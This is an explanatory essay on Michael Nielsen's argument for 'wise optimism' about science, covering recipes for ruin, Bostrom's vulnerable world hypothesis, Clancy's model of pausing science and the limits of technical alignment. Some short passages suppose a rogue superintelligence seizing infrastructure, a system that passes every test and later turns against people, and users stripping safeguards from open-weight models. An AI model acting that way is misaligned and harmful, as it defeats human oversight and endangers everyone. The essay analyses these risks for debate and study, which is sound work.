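# Michael Nielsen's "How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?"

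## What does Nielsen mean by a wise optimist?

In December 2024 the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen published *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, a long essay about whether people who fear where science is leading can still be optimists. Nielsen, a research fellow at the Astera Institute in California, thinks a deeper understanding of nature may eventually give ordinary people the means to end civilization. He concludes that optimism is still possible as long as optimists treat safety as something people have to produce.

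Most of the essay concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which Nielsen means a system that can rapidly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks far better than an intelligent human. He leaves out tasks with no clear notion of "better" and tasks where people are already near the ceiling, such as noughts and crosses. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) need only learn to do such tasks about as well as an intelligent human, or better. The argument does not depend on how close today's language models are to either. In 2024 Nielsen guessed, with low confidence, that ASI was one to three decades away. He uses "existential risk" to mean a threat that could plausibly kill every human being.

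The essay has three parts. In the first, Nielsen describes the danger, including the prospect of "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple procedures for mass destruction. In the second, he imagines what a good distant future might contain, and in the third, he asks how a civilization could keep its safety equal to the power of its technology.

### From faster science to second thoughts

For most of his career, Nielsen worked to speed up science. He spent fifteen years on quantum computing and co-wrote its standard textbook with Isaac Chuang. He then turned to how science is organized, publishing a book on open science in 2011 and, in 2022, another with Kanjun Qiu on redesigning scientific institutions. In between, he wrote a free online book on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. In *Which Future?* (2026), the text of a talk he gave that January, Nielsen says that Greg Brockman,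 a co-founder of OpenAI, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, credit that book with helping to draw them into the field.

He also took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, but then declined any further involvement. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Michael Nielsen on Collaboration, Quantum Computing, and Civilization's Fragility* (2024), he said this was partly because he doubted that pursuing AGI was wise. But it was mainly because AI had become fashionable and would attract plenty of people without him, so he thought he should do something else.

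Nielsen's doubts grew, and by November 2023 he had begun to question whether accelerating science and technology was a good idea at all, as he said in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, he calls the conflict "sometimes gut-wrenching". He considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist, and taking his neural networks book offline, but decided these were reflexes he had not yet thought through.

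Nielsen's earlier work is close to progress studies, a movement that Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, named in a 2019 article in *The Atlantic*. Its members study why scientific and economic progress happens and look for institutions that would produce more of it. They argue on moral grounds that past progress made people healthier, richer and longer-lived, so slow progress leads to deaths that faster progress would have prevented, even if nobody notices them. Nielsen and Collison had also written a well-known article arguing that scientific progress was slowing. The 2024 essay never uses the movement's name, but Nielsen thanks Collison, Cowen and Jason Crawford, another leading writer in the movement, for discussions that shaped his view.

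The case for faster science relies on correcting mistakes afterwards, which isn't possible after an existential catastrophe. Nielsen had long believed that society should pursue research aggressively and restrict only the applications that are plainly harmful. For example, a society can ban leaded gasoline and keep the chemistry. But if an application killed everyone, nobody would be left to ban it, and speeding up science in general brings such an application closer along with the cures. Slowing everything down also has a drawback, since it delays vaccines and other defenses.

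People in the progress movement can share the worry. Eight months before the essay appeared, Cowen told Nielsen that his "fundamental worry", with or without AI, was that nuclear weapons would become cheap. He thought that if someone could destroy a city for $50,000, "we're done for". Nielsen replied that pathogens and computer security concerned him more.

### Accels, decels and coceleration

By 2024, public argument about ASI had settled into two camps. The "accels" want to speed up work on ASI and deny or minimize the existential risk. The "decels", or "doomers", think the risk is considerable and see little hope except in stopping that work. Nielsen warns that both descriptions are caricatures of loose and fast-changing movements. He also distrusts the labels, including his own, because people rally around them, and what people want to happen affects what they believe is true.

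Nielsen hears people on all sides assume that an optimist about the future must deny the risk. He treats the existence of a danger as a question of fact, and optimism as a way of responding to it.

Over four centuries, technology has made individuals far more powerful while violence between people has fallen, which gives optimists some real evidence. Nielsen credits shared norms, institutions and habits of cooperation for this, and half-jokingly calls it the "Kumbaya" model. He says many accels treat the trend as nearly inevitable and leave safety to others, and he reports seeing some of them celebrate when OpenAI's safety team fell apart in 2024. Nielsen thinks the trend took enormous ingenuity to achieve and will take a great deal more to continue once ASI arrives.

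Nielsen distinguishes wise optimism from foolish optimism. He compares a foolish optimist to a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism", denies the cancer and carries on as before. A wise optimist accepts the diagnosis and then looks for a treatment. Nielsen argues that optimists of both kinds make the future because they have the drive to act, and that the foolish ones tend to make the bad futures. A wise optimist need not predict that things will go well, and Nielsen himself sees no guaranteed solution.

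The cancer comparison is limited because the patient has a diagnosis, while the accels dispute whether humanity has one. Nielsen does write "if there really is xrisk", so his charge of foolishness is conditional, but the label "denialist" hardly fits someone who has studied the evidence and found the danger small. He was more generous a few months later, in March 2025, when he told the podcast host Sina in *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology* that some who favor acceleration had thought very hard about what was best for the world. He compared the dispute to early climate science, in which Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about carbon dioxide from models that were each partly right. By that comparison, nobody has a good enough model of AI, so it is premature to call one side foolish.

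Nielsen calls his third position coceleration, which means developing safety and capabilities together, provided safety stays sufficient. He intends it as a verb form of differential technological development, the older idea of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A "cocel" agrees with the decels that the default outcome is probably very bad but, like the accels, takes seriously the promise of ASI and the harm that too much caution can do, from heavy-handed regulators to tyranny.

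A cocel's position depends largely on whether safety can keep pace with capabilities. If it can, a cocel can look much like an accel who spends heavily on protection; if not, capabilities must wait, which is what the decels want. The definition does not specify who judges what is sufficient, or how. Nielsen had begun as an instinctive decelerationist, and wrote only that coceleration was worth developing in detail. In the interview with Sina, after the essay, he said his instinct was still to slow down "very strongly", but that he had little optimism about this happening.

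### Imagination before prediction

Writers on AI safety often forecast how many years remain until AGI or how probable doom is. Nielsen objects that this is the view of an outsider watching events. People build ASI, so they partly decide when it arrives. Prediction also depends on earlier imagination, since nobody would be forecasting ASI if Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good had not first conceived of thinking machines.

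Before turning to remedies, Nielsen tries to picture a future worth wanting, which he calls "a loving plurality of posthumanities". In it, humans would live alongside many new kinds of mind, including uploaded people, people joined to computers, and artificial superintelligences. He imagines an end to hunger and aging, matter that people can program like software, and forms of consciousness that differ from ours as much as ours differs from a rock's. To suggest how early humanity is in its history, he notes that it uses about 200 petawatt-hours of energy a year, while the sun puts out more than ten trillion times as much.

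Nielsen told Sina that the phrase is a label for a very broad range of possible outcomes and doesn't describe a particular scenario. That makes it hard to argue with, but also hard to work toward. He concedes that the passage lacks concrete detail and includes much about technology but little about meaning or social organization. Nottingham, a reader of the 2026 talk *Which Future?*, similarly noticed that it doesn't list possible futures to choose from, despite its title.

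Nielsen proposes to improve thin visions of the future by coming up with better "hyper-entities". A hyper-entity is an imagined future object, or class of objects, with nothing directly comparable today. Examples include a city on Mars, space elevators and world government. Lasers and the contraceptive pill were hyper-entities until somebody made them. A dragon doesn't count because nobody imagines dragons as part of the future, but a genetically engineered dragon would.

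Nielsen works through the example of AGI. In the 1950s Turing proposed his test for machine intelligence, John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence", and McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon ran the first workshop on the subject. They had only a vague idea of how to build what they described, but they described it concretely enough for others to adopt it as a goal. Over the following decades, scientists took small steps towards it and novelists explored what it might mean. Nielsen observes that by 2024 one could meet hundreds of people at certain San Francisco parties who had organized their lives around AGI, although it did not exist. He calls shared belief the most valuable accelerant of AGI, and expects that AGI would arrive considerably later if it became as unpopular as the Vietnam War did in its later stages.

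Nielsen has the impression, though he says he hasn't studied it in detail, that the deepest hyper-entities start in basic science. Many first appear in what he calls vision papers, which explore a possibility without data or hard results, as Turing's did. Scientific fields discourage such papers with good reason, because strict standards make a field productive. He therefore suggests supporting them separately, through a journal or a Vision Prize. He also suggests perhaps having an anti-prize for the invention that has most damaged civilization, named after Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded gasoline and CFCs.

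AGI is an awkward example for this program because it is the most successful hyper-entity and also the one Nielsen fears most. The discipline he wants would check imagined objects against known science, which would rule out perpetual motion machines but not distinguish a good future from a terrible one. He specifies that the prize should be for *beneficial* visions, so its judges would need to tell the difference in advance, and his own account of physics before the atomic bomb suggests how hard that is. He has since extended his emphasis on imagination to ethics, arguing in *The Unimagined Good* (2026) that moral progress often comes from conceiving a new kind of good act, while much everyday moral thinking only picks the best option from an existing list.

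### "Hubris in pessimism"

Imagining a good future does not make it likely, so Nielsen also bases his optimism on experience. He grew up in Australia expecting catastrophe from threats such as the ozone hole, acid rain, nuclear war, overpopulation and peak oil. Many of his teachers thought such problems might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. At about fourteen he read *The Cold and the Dark*, a book on the aftermath of nuclear war, and came to think such a war was likely. In his twenties he noticed that many of the predictions had not come true. Governments had dealt with the ozone hole by treaty, and acid rain had faded for reasons he says he only partly understands.

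Nielsen concludes that there is often "a type of hubris in pessimism", because people go from "I don't know of a solution" to "there is no solution", as if they would have heard of any solution that existed. The essay closes with a story about the physicist Richard Feynman. After leaving the Manhattan Project, Feynman sat in a New York restaurant and worked out how much of the city a Hiroshima-sized bomb would flatten. When he saw people building bridges, he thought they were crazy. Almost forty years later, he was glad they had gone ahead.

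This is logically sound but modest. Not knowing a solution doesn't show whether one exists. Any encouragement has to come from the track record, which has two weaknesses.

Only survivors can look back on humanity's record of avoiding extinction. If the yearly chance of extinction since the first atomic test in 1945 had been 1 in 50, humanity would have had about a one-in-five chance of lasting the 79 years until Nielsen's essay. At 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been above nine in ten. Anyone alive in 2024 would see the same unbroken record in both cases. Philosophers disagree about how much such a record can prove, but it is plainly weaker evidence than it feels. This objection does not apply to everything on Nielsen's list. Acid rain and a thinner ozone layer would have left plenty of people alive to report the failure, so the successes against them are evidence that societies can respond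 to a slow, visible harm.

It applies more strongly to Feynman's story. The bridge-builders may have been right to build, but they were also lucky, and Nielsen supplies some of the evidence. In a footnote to the essay, he says that people who defend nuclear weapons as a force for peace wrongly think 79 years is an impressive time for a species to survive. Feynman's forty years is about half that. In 2026, Nielsen said that people who consider the nuclear threat over are "confusing a lacuna for a cessation", and recalled that at least twice a single person, first Vasili Arkhipov and later Stanislav Petrov, had chosen to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange.

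The other weakness is speed. People took decades to understand the damage that CFCs do to the ozone layer, and they had the time. Nielsen points out that "a very slow-moving species" discovered all the threats known so far, whereas ASI might discover new ones ten or a hundred times faster. Defenses often need whole societies to coordinate, so they develop only as fast as institutions act. Nielsen granted much of this in 2023, when he said he could not see the usual cycle of threat and response coping with a technology that was both powerful enough and easy enough for individuals to make, so something stronger would have to replace that cycle.

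His optimism therefore depends on work that people have yet to do. In the interview with Sina, he described the problem using the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon's term "ingenuity gap", which is the gap between the problems a society faces and its capacity to solve them. Societies that let this gap grow too wide do not last. How wide it could become depends a good deal on which dangerous technologies remain to be discovered and how cheap they turn out to be.

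## Could science put mass destruction within anyone's reach?

Nielsen starts with a simple graph of how much good and how much harm ordinary individuals and small groups can do. Both curves rise as people understand nature better and build more powerful technologies. A horizontal line marks the level of harm that would be catastrophic for all of humanity. Anders Behring Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, which was horrifying but did not threaten civilization. Nielsen asks how much more damage someone like Breivik could do with later technology. Nielsen leaves out the leaders of the great powers, who have for decades been able to end civilization. Artificial superintelligence would make the curves steeper, so the harm would reach the line sooner.

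His second graph shows a person's effective ability to do harm, which has risen and fallen over time but never grown explosively. The graph reflects the long fall in violence and seems to contradict the first.

The two graphs are compatible because one shows what technology would let a person do if nothing prevented it, and the other shows what a person can do in a society with laws, vaccines and habits of cooperation. The difference between them is the safety that Nielsen says people must keep supplying.

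That is a fair account of the past. But rates of violence are averages, so a long fall in murders and wars is weak evidence about the risk of a rare event that could kill most people at once.

### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen calls a technology a "recipe for ruin" if it is simple, easy to follow, and cheap enough that an individual or small group with a typical education and typical resources could use it to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nuclear weapons cost too much to qualify, since the material they need is scarce and governments guard it. An ordinary fire is cheap and easy to start but does too little damage. Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today.

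In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could build a world-destroying device without arousing suspicion. Imagining an oracle separates two questions that people often confuse, whether a recipe for such a device exists and whether any human or machine could find it.

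Nielsen has not been consistent about how much damage counts. The 2024 essay requires "catastrophic damage". In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the text of a talk from that April, he describes ending humanity or perhaps killing more than 90% of people, and in the 2026 talk he mentions only ending humanity. The difference matters because a cheap way to kill millions would not be an existential risk in his sense, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

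Nielsen uses Ice-9, a fictional substance from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, to show that destroying the world might not take an enormous amount of energy. Ice-9 is a form of water that is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more Ice-9, so a single seed could freeze the oceans. It needs no great source of energy because it only rearranges matter that is already there. A common objection is that if Ice-9 were possible, the oceans would have produced it by chance long ago. Nielsen agrees that this makes an accident unlikely, but he argues that someone might still create such a substance deliberately, because random motion has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules and a designer who understood water would not search at random.

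In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen invents another example, a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers flames, so the inhabitants have never seen fire and have no reason to fear it. Once they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set the whole planet alight. The example shows that a civilization could live with such a weakness for a long time without suspecting it, though it doesn't make it more likely that Earth has one.

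It also shows how much danger depends on the surroundings, since the same spark is harmless on most of Earth. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune. The order in which technologies arrive matters too, because long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield exists before many countries have them. Nielsen used to have some sympathy for the view that technology unfolds along a fixed path. He now thinks the possibilities multiply so fast that people will never invent most of them, and that institutions therefore have some influence over which ones appear.

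Nielsen uses the term "dominant" for recipes that might be extremely hard to defend against in any environment. His extreme example is a cheap method for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He finds it more plausible that someone could make "grey goo", tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the environment. The only protection against a dominant recipe would probably be never to develop it, which means closing off the research that leads to it.

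For recipes that are not dominant, much of the risk depends on how many people have the means to carry them out. For example, suppose *n* people could carry out a recipe and each has an independent chance *p* of trying in any year. The chance that nobody tries that year is (1−*p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, this is about 0.1% a year for 1,000 people and 63% for a million. To reduce the 63% to 1%, society would have to make each person about a hundred times less likely to try.

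Real people do not act independently, and an attempt may fail. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that made chemical weapons in the 1990s, had more than 10,000 recruits, but Nielsen notes that most of them knew nothing about the weapons. The attacks killed dozens of people rather than millions. Still, the formula helps connect the two graphs. Technology raises *n*, while norms and policing lower *p*, and the yearly risk stays level only if *p* falls about as fast as *n* grows.

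### Black balls, lions and lambs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described a similar danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom credits luck for the fact that humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and he notes that humanity cannot uninvent a technology once it has been drawn.

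Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most abhorred crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

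Recipes for ruin match only one of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability, the type in which mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals. The other three are weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, small harms by many people that add up to disaster, and discoveries that destroy civilization by accident.

Nielsen says he developed his analysis independently of Bostrom, though later. He finds Bostrom's urn metaphor misleading in several ways, partly because a ball is black before anyone draws it, whereas a technology's danger depends on the world it enters. He admits that "recipe" has the same fault, that balls in shades of gray convey degrees of danger better, and that he may be partial to his own phrase. The disagreement is mostly about the metaphor, since Bostrom's definition already depends on how the world is governed, and he describes vulnerabilities as opening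 and closing as technology changes.

By 2026 Nielsen had recast the hypothesis as the "vulnerable world problem". He thinks it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but not extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence by spending a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he says, bioengineering plausibly lets smaller actors do world-changing damage far more cheaply. This version gives people something to work on, although Nielsen offers no scale for measuring vulnerability.

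The mathematician John von Neumann argued in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* that we can't stop dangerous research and keep the useful kind, because helpful and harmful techniques are too entangled for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought military secrecy had kept classified science apart from open science for perhaps half a decade, and that only ending all technological progress would hold back the harmful part for good. Nielsen makes the same point about biology, where someone who learns to adjust a process to help a patient can often adjust it to cause harm.

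Von Neumann gives good reason to expect dangerous knowledge to arrive along with useful knowledge, but he does not show that it will be easy to use. Nuclear physics is the standard example of science that is both useful and dangerous, and nuclear weapons are still out of reach for almost everyone. A delay of a few years may also be worthwhile. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Matt Clancy (2023) replies to von Neumann that if AI is about to transform the world, giving protective technologies a head start of several years could be quite valuable.

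### Arguing without an example

Nielsen thinks people are likely to discover recipes for ruin one day if today's institutions continue, and that ASI would greatly hasten this. He does not try to prove it, and asks readers to accept it as a premise. In his 2023 notes on ASI, Nielsen explains the lack of proof by three "persuasion paradoxes":

- The most direct argument for an existential risk would be a detailed, workable path to extinction, and publishing one would create the risk.
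- A sufficiently strong warning is likely to change what people do, and so prevent the disaster.
- If a person can describe a path to ruin in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence.

Nielsen appeals to expert intuition rather than proof. He suspects that many economists dismiss existential risk because they have less feeling than physicists and chemists for how much potential is hidden in matter. Even experts can underestimate it. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, said the atomic bomb would never go off. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients was inert.

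The paradoxes excuse only part of the gap. The danger of publishing details is a good reason to withhold a recipe, but people can make a strong case without one. Nielsen mentions the scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They explained the danger in *Science* and publicly abandoned the work. When a warning prevents a disaster, the prediction is hard to check afterwards, but the argument has still succeeded. The limits of human foresight are a more serious obstacle, but they weaken confidence equally in either direction. If nobody can describe what an ASI would discover, nobody can be sure that it would discover recipes for ruin. Nielsen concedes that the paradoxes would hold even if the whole worry were "total baloney".

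Expert intuition does not settle the question either. Physicists may well be better judges of what matter can do, but a recipe for ruin also has to be cheap, and economists study scarcity. Leahy and the Castle Bravo team were wrong about particular weapons, but physicists correctly concluded in 1946 that a thermonuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The evidence is enough to take recipes for ruin seriously, but not to call them likely.

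### Putting numbers on faster science

Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the same trade-off. In his model, society pauses science for a year. People eventually have lower incomes and shorter lives, because each year of science raises later incomes by about 0.25% and improves health. But the pause also delays by one year a "time of perils" in which many more people can engineer pandemics. The model covers no other danger, and Clancy deliberately leaves out risks from advanced AI.

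For the size of the danger, he used a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-term predictions, and the rest were subject experts. Clancy worked out what their answers implied about how much the time of perils would raise each person's yearly chance of death:

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
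| Equivalent in extra pandemics as deadly as Covid-19 in 2021 | One every 48 years | One every 2.5 years |
| Yearly chance of human extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better | About 19,000 years of the world's present welfare | About 95 years |

The first two rows support continuing science over pausing it. In the version of the model with more realistic health gains, a pause becomes worthwhile only if the added yearly chance of death exceeds about 0.13%, more than three times the experts' figure. If there is no time of perils, a dollar spent on science does about 69 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. This falls to 68 times with the superforecasters' estimate and 48 times with the experts'.

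The answer changes when the risk of extinction is included, as the last two rows show. Using the experts' forecast, Clancy finds that a pause is better even if the long-run future is worth only about a century of present welfare. The future would have to be worth far more to justify a pause under the superforecasters' forecast, which Clancy leans towards. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part.

The study supports Nielsen's decision to concentrate on the worst outcomes, because lesser disasters do not outweigh the benefits of science in the model. It cannot test his claim about ASI, but Clancy considers the possibility that the dangerous knowledge is already published and that AI will make it usable. In that case, pausing ordinary science would not make anyone safer, and any useful delay would have to be a delay in AI.

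### Would superintelligence speed up discovery?

Nielsen says he would probably leave this problem to future generations if ASI were not on the horizon. His urgency depends on ASI making science much faster, but critics reply that science is often limited by things other than intelligence. Experiments take time, instruments cost money, and some observations take decades. On this view, even "an army of super-Einsteins" might help surprisingly little.

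Nielsen takes this objection seriously. Some problems are hard to think through, while others need expensive equipment, such as the giant particle accelerator used in the search for the Higgs boson. Many also depend on accidents of history. For example, nobody could work out from the laws of physics alone that human bodies use DNA, because that depends on how life on Earth happened to evolve. Where scientists already have very accurate theories, thinking and simulation can go much further. He expects ASI to remove many of today's bottlenecks, for example by using robots to collect data, but he also expects new ones to appear. He accepts that ASI might speed up science enormously and still not find a recipe for ruin.

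In the April 2025 talk, Nielsen gives some early examples of AI speeding up technical work. DeepMind's AlphaChip takes hours to produce chip layouts that would take people weeks or months, and AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures by training on publicly available data. By January 2026 Nielsen saw "very early signs" that science and technology as a whole might accelerate, though he left the argument for another talk.

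AlphaFold learned from data that already existed, so its success does not show that AI doesn't need new experiments. Nielsen also reports that experts disagree sharply about whether AI will be able to design biological systems largely from scratch, though he thinks progress is fast enough to take the goal seriously. A recipe for ruin would probably involve physical materials or living things, so this disagreement bears on his premise.

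### Is a rogue superintelligence a recipe for ruin?

An ASI might also kill people without discovering anything. One reader of the April 2025 talk objected that AI systems could run ordinary robots and more and more of the world's infrastructure, and together cut people off from what they need to live, without needing a cheap recipe for mass destruction. The reader expected Nielsen to reply that the AI itself was the dangerous technology, but thought this would stretch the idea of a recipe, which usually means something people can deploy with few resources.

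Nielsen's texts conflict on whether a rogue ASI counts as a recipe for ruin. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he says that a very large and expensive one does not, because of the expense, but that one built from a simple recipe and run on modest hardware would, if nobody could defend against it. In January 2026 he dropped the distinction and called ASI itself "a kind of recipe for ruin", with loss of control as a special case of his broader argument. By his earlier definition, this is wrong for any ASI that needs a vast data center.

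Falling costs could narrow the gap. In 2023 Nielsen pointed out that small open-source groups could already beat GPT-3, a language model that had taken a large team and a lot of money to build only a few years before. But the first rogue ASI might do its damage while such systems were still expensive. Bostrom's wider scheme covers this case better because it includes powerful actors who have incentives to take catastrophic risks.

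A society would need to watch the millions of people who could use a cheap recipe, but only the few organizations that could build an expensive ASI. Nielsen nevertheless treats both as the same basic problem of too much destructive power, whether people or machines wield it. He therefore thinks keeping ASI under human control would remove only part of the danger.

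## Why would aligned AI systems not be enough?

Nielsen's reasons are partly economic. AI companies already work hard to make their systems follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests, and he thinks they do so largely because it helps them sell. He worries that protections that won't make money soon will be neglected.

### The safety loop

The "safety loop" is Nielsen's term for the process in which people notice a harm and fix its cause. Companies run this loop quickly when their products hurt customers immediately and visibly, because those customers stop buying. He calls the result market-supplied safety, meaning safety that companies have a short-term commercial interest in providing. Companies often act before any accident because they know, for example, that sales of a toaster would fall if it electrocuted people.

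Nielsen's AI example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users quickly taught it to use racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. He says the fiasco encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop better training methods. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. Another is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles.

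His main example from outside AI is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, which entered service in 1952. In the 2026 talk, Nielsen said that three Comets broke up in flight in the first year because cracks formed at the corners of their square windows. He withdrew the part about the windows that March, after Soren Bjornstad told him it was a myth based on a misreading of the accident report. The timing was also wrong, since the three aircraft broke up between May 1953 and April 1954. The first was lost in a storm. Investigators blamed metal fatigue in the pressurized cabin for the second crash and thought it the likely cause of the third. De Havilland strengthened the Comet, and a new version carried passengers from 1958, although the 2024 essay implies that the plane disappeared. By then, American rivals had learned from the crashes and were taking the market.

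The market made flying safer with government help. The British government grounded the Comet, and government engineers found the weakness by repeatedly pressurizing a fuselage in a water tank until it failed. Nielsen allows for a "regulatory assist", but in aviation that help is very large. He notes that airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fifty-fold in fifty years, which is evidence of what markets and regulators can achieve together.

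Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make. The man said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which is very slightly safer, but passengers hate it. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how strong the market demand for safety is. It also shows the limit of that demand, because airlines won't adopt safety measures that their customers dislike.

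The loop works badly when a harm takes decades to appear, is hard to measure, or falls on people who never bought the product, as with asbestos, leaded gasoline and carbon dioxide. Nielsen calls the missing protection non-market safety, meaning safety that is not in companies' short-term commercial interest to provide. Many carmakers, for example, long opposed seatbelt laws.

Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. This removed a danger that customers could see, but CFCs damaged the ozone layer, a harm customers could not see. Governments dealt with that damage through the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the first treaties that every UN member ratified.

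Nielsen says Du Pont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, dithered over the change and then supported it, partly because it had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from them. He credits the company with considerable foresight. But Du Pont had cut back its search around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and revived it in 1986, when an international agreement was in prospect. This suggests that a credible prospect of regulation can lead companies to supply safety they would otherwise neglect.

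Nielsen thinks that the worse people expect a threat to be, the better they respond, provided they agree it exists. People eventually agreed that ozone depletion was a threat, but experts still disagree about whether ASI is an existential risk. He says some companies encourage doubt because they profit from it.

### Civilization's alignment problem

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean technical alignment, which is work to make AI systems themselves follow their users' intent and stay within agreed limits. Nielsen compares following intent to a car having a working steering wheel, and the limits to rules about the car's speed, noise and pollution. He considers technical alignment a small part of civilization's alignment problem, which is to keep safety equal to the power of new technology while preserving liberal values.

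No civilization solves this problem for good, because each powerful technology raises it again. The HFCs that replaced CFCs, for example, are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too. Nielsen argues that even if ASIs wiped out humanity, they would still have to stop one another from wiping out the rest, and they would have reason to fear their own successors. He also argues that enhancing human brains to keep up with ASI would not solve the problem, since enhanced people could also discover and misuse dangerous technologies.

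Nielsen admits that his version of the problem may sound like "motherhood and apple pie", but it has the practical consequence that technical alignment becomes a means to an end. In a postscript he added in June to the April 2025 talk, he compares technical alignment to arm strength in swimming. A swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics should strengthen them, but one who concentrates only on arm strength will eventually swim worse.

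### Where technical alignment falls short

A perfectly obedient system would also obey Vladimir Putin or a doomsday cult. Developers can make it refuse some requests, but then somebody has to decide which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Nielsen distrusts anyone with that much control over what people can learn. In the April 2025 talk, Nielsen adds that unrestricted systems are easier to build, because understanding reality is a clear goal, while limits depend on social agreement, which keeps changing. Refusals can still reduce the number of people able to do great harm, even if some users get around them.

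Aligned systems help less if people can easily switch to unaligned ones. Nielsen accepts that the first artificial superintelligence may be expensive and well aligned, but he expects later ones to be cheaper and to have different values, because know-how spreads. He describes San Francisco researchers who have worked at several leading companies, live together and go to the same parties. He therefore thinks that banning open models would not delay this for long. Researchers have also shown that people can remove the safeguards from models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public.

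Events since 2024 mostly support Nielsen on this. By December 2026 the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were only months behind the strongest public models, though the leading companies had stronger unreleased ones. If the same gap applied to ASI, societies would have months rather than years to prepare for versions that anyone could modify. But open-weight models are public because a few well-funded developers choose to release them, and governments could influence that choice more easily than they could stop researchers from sharing ideas informally.

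Nielsen also argues that safety depends on a system's surroundings, not on the system alone. For example, people protect houses from fire with building codes, fire-resistant materials and alarms, rather than by trying to make matches that can't burn a house down. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on such protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. He expects that protecting against what ASI might discover will be similarly slow and expensive.

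Safety matches weaken the comparison a little. They replaced matches that lit too easily by accident, and they made people safer even though arsonists can use them just as well. Technical alignment may likewise be better at preventing accidents than deliberate harm. That would still be very valuable, since losing control of an ASI could be the worst accident in history.

Nielsen's most serious objection is that alignment work can increase the danger. It makes AI systems more useful and less embarrassing, so more people buy them and investors fund stronger ones. Dangerous capabilities may then arrive before societies have built defenses. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, and its success helped start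 a race towards ASI. Nielsen grants that such techniques also reduce the danger of losing control of AI, at least in the short term.

However, some technical alignment is non-market safety by Nielsen's own criteria. A rude chatbot embarrasses its maker the same day, so the maker has a commercial reason to fix it. Companies have a much weaker commercial reason to prevent a system from passing every test and then turning against people years later, since this would harm everyone and customers would have no warning. Nielsen acknowledges that technical alignment and market-supplied safety overlap a lot but are not the same. Yet he assumes in the postscript that alignment work is likely always to be well supplied, which may be true only of the work that companies have a commercial reason to do.

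### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

People had criticized RLHF on similar grounds before Nielsen did. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work on it from 2017 to 2020 and said he was not persuaded by arguments that it had done overall harm. He claimed that alignment research should address real alignment problems, not that all RLHF research is useful.

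In the comments, Christiano argued that RLHF mattered less to ChatGPT than his critics believed. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that other people would probably have developed RLHF anyway. In his view, ChatGPT made such an impression because the public had underestimated language models, and GPT-4 would probably have corrected this soon afterwards. He estimated that ChatGPT's release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

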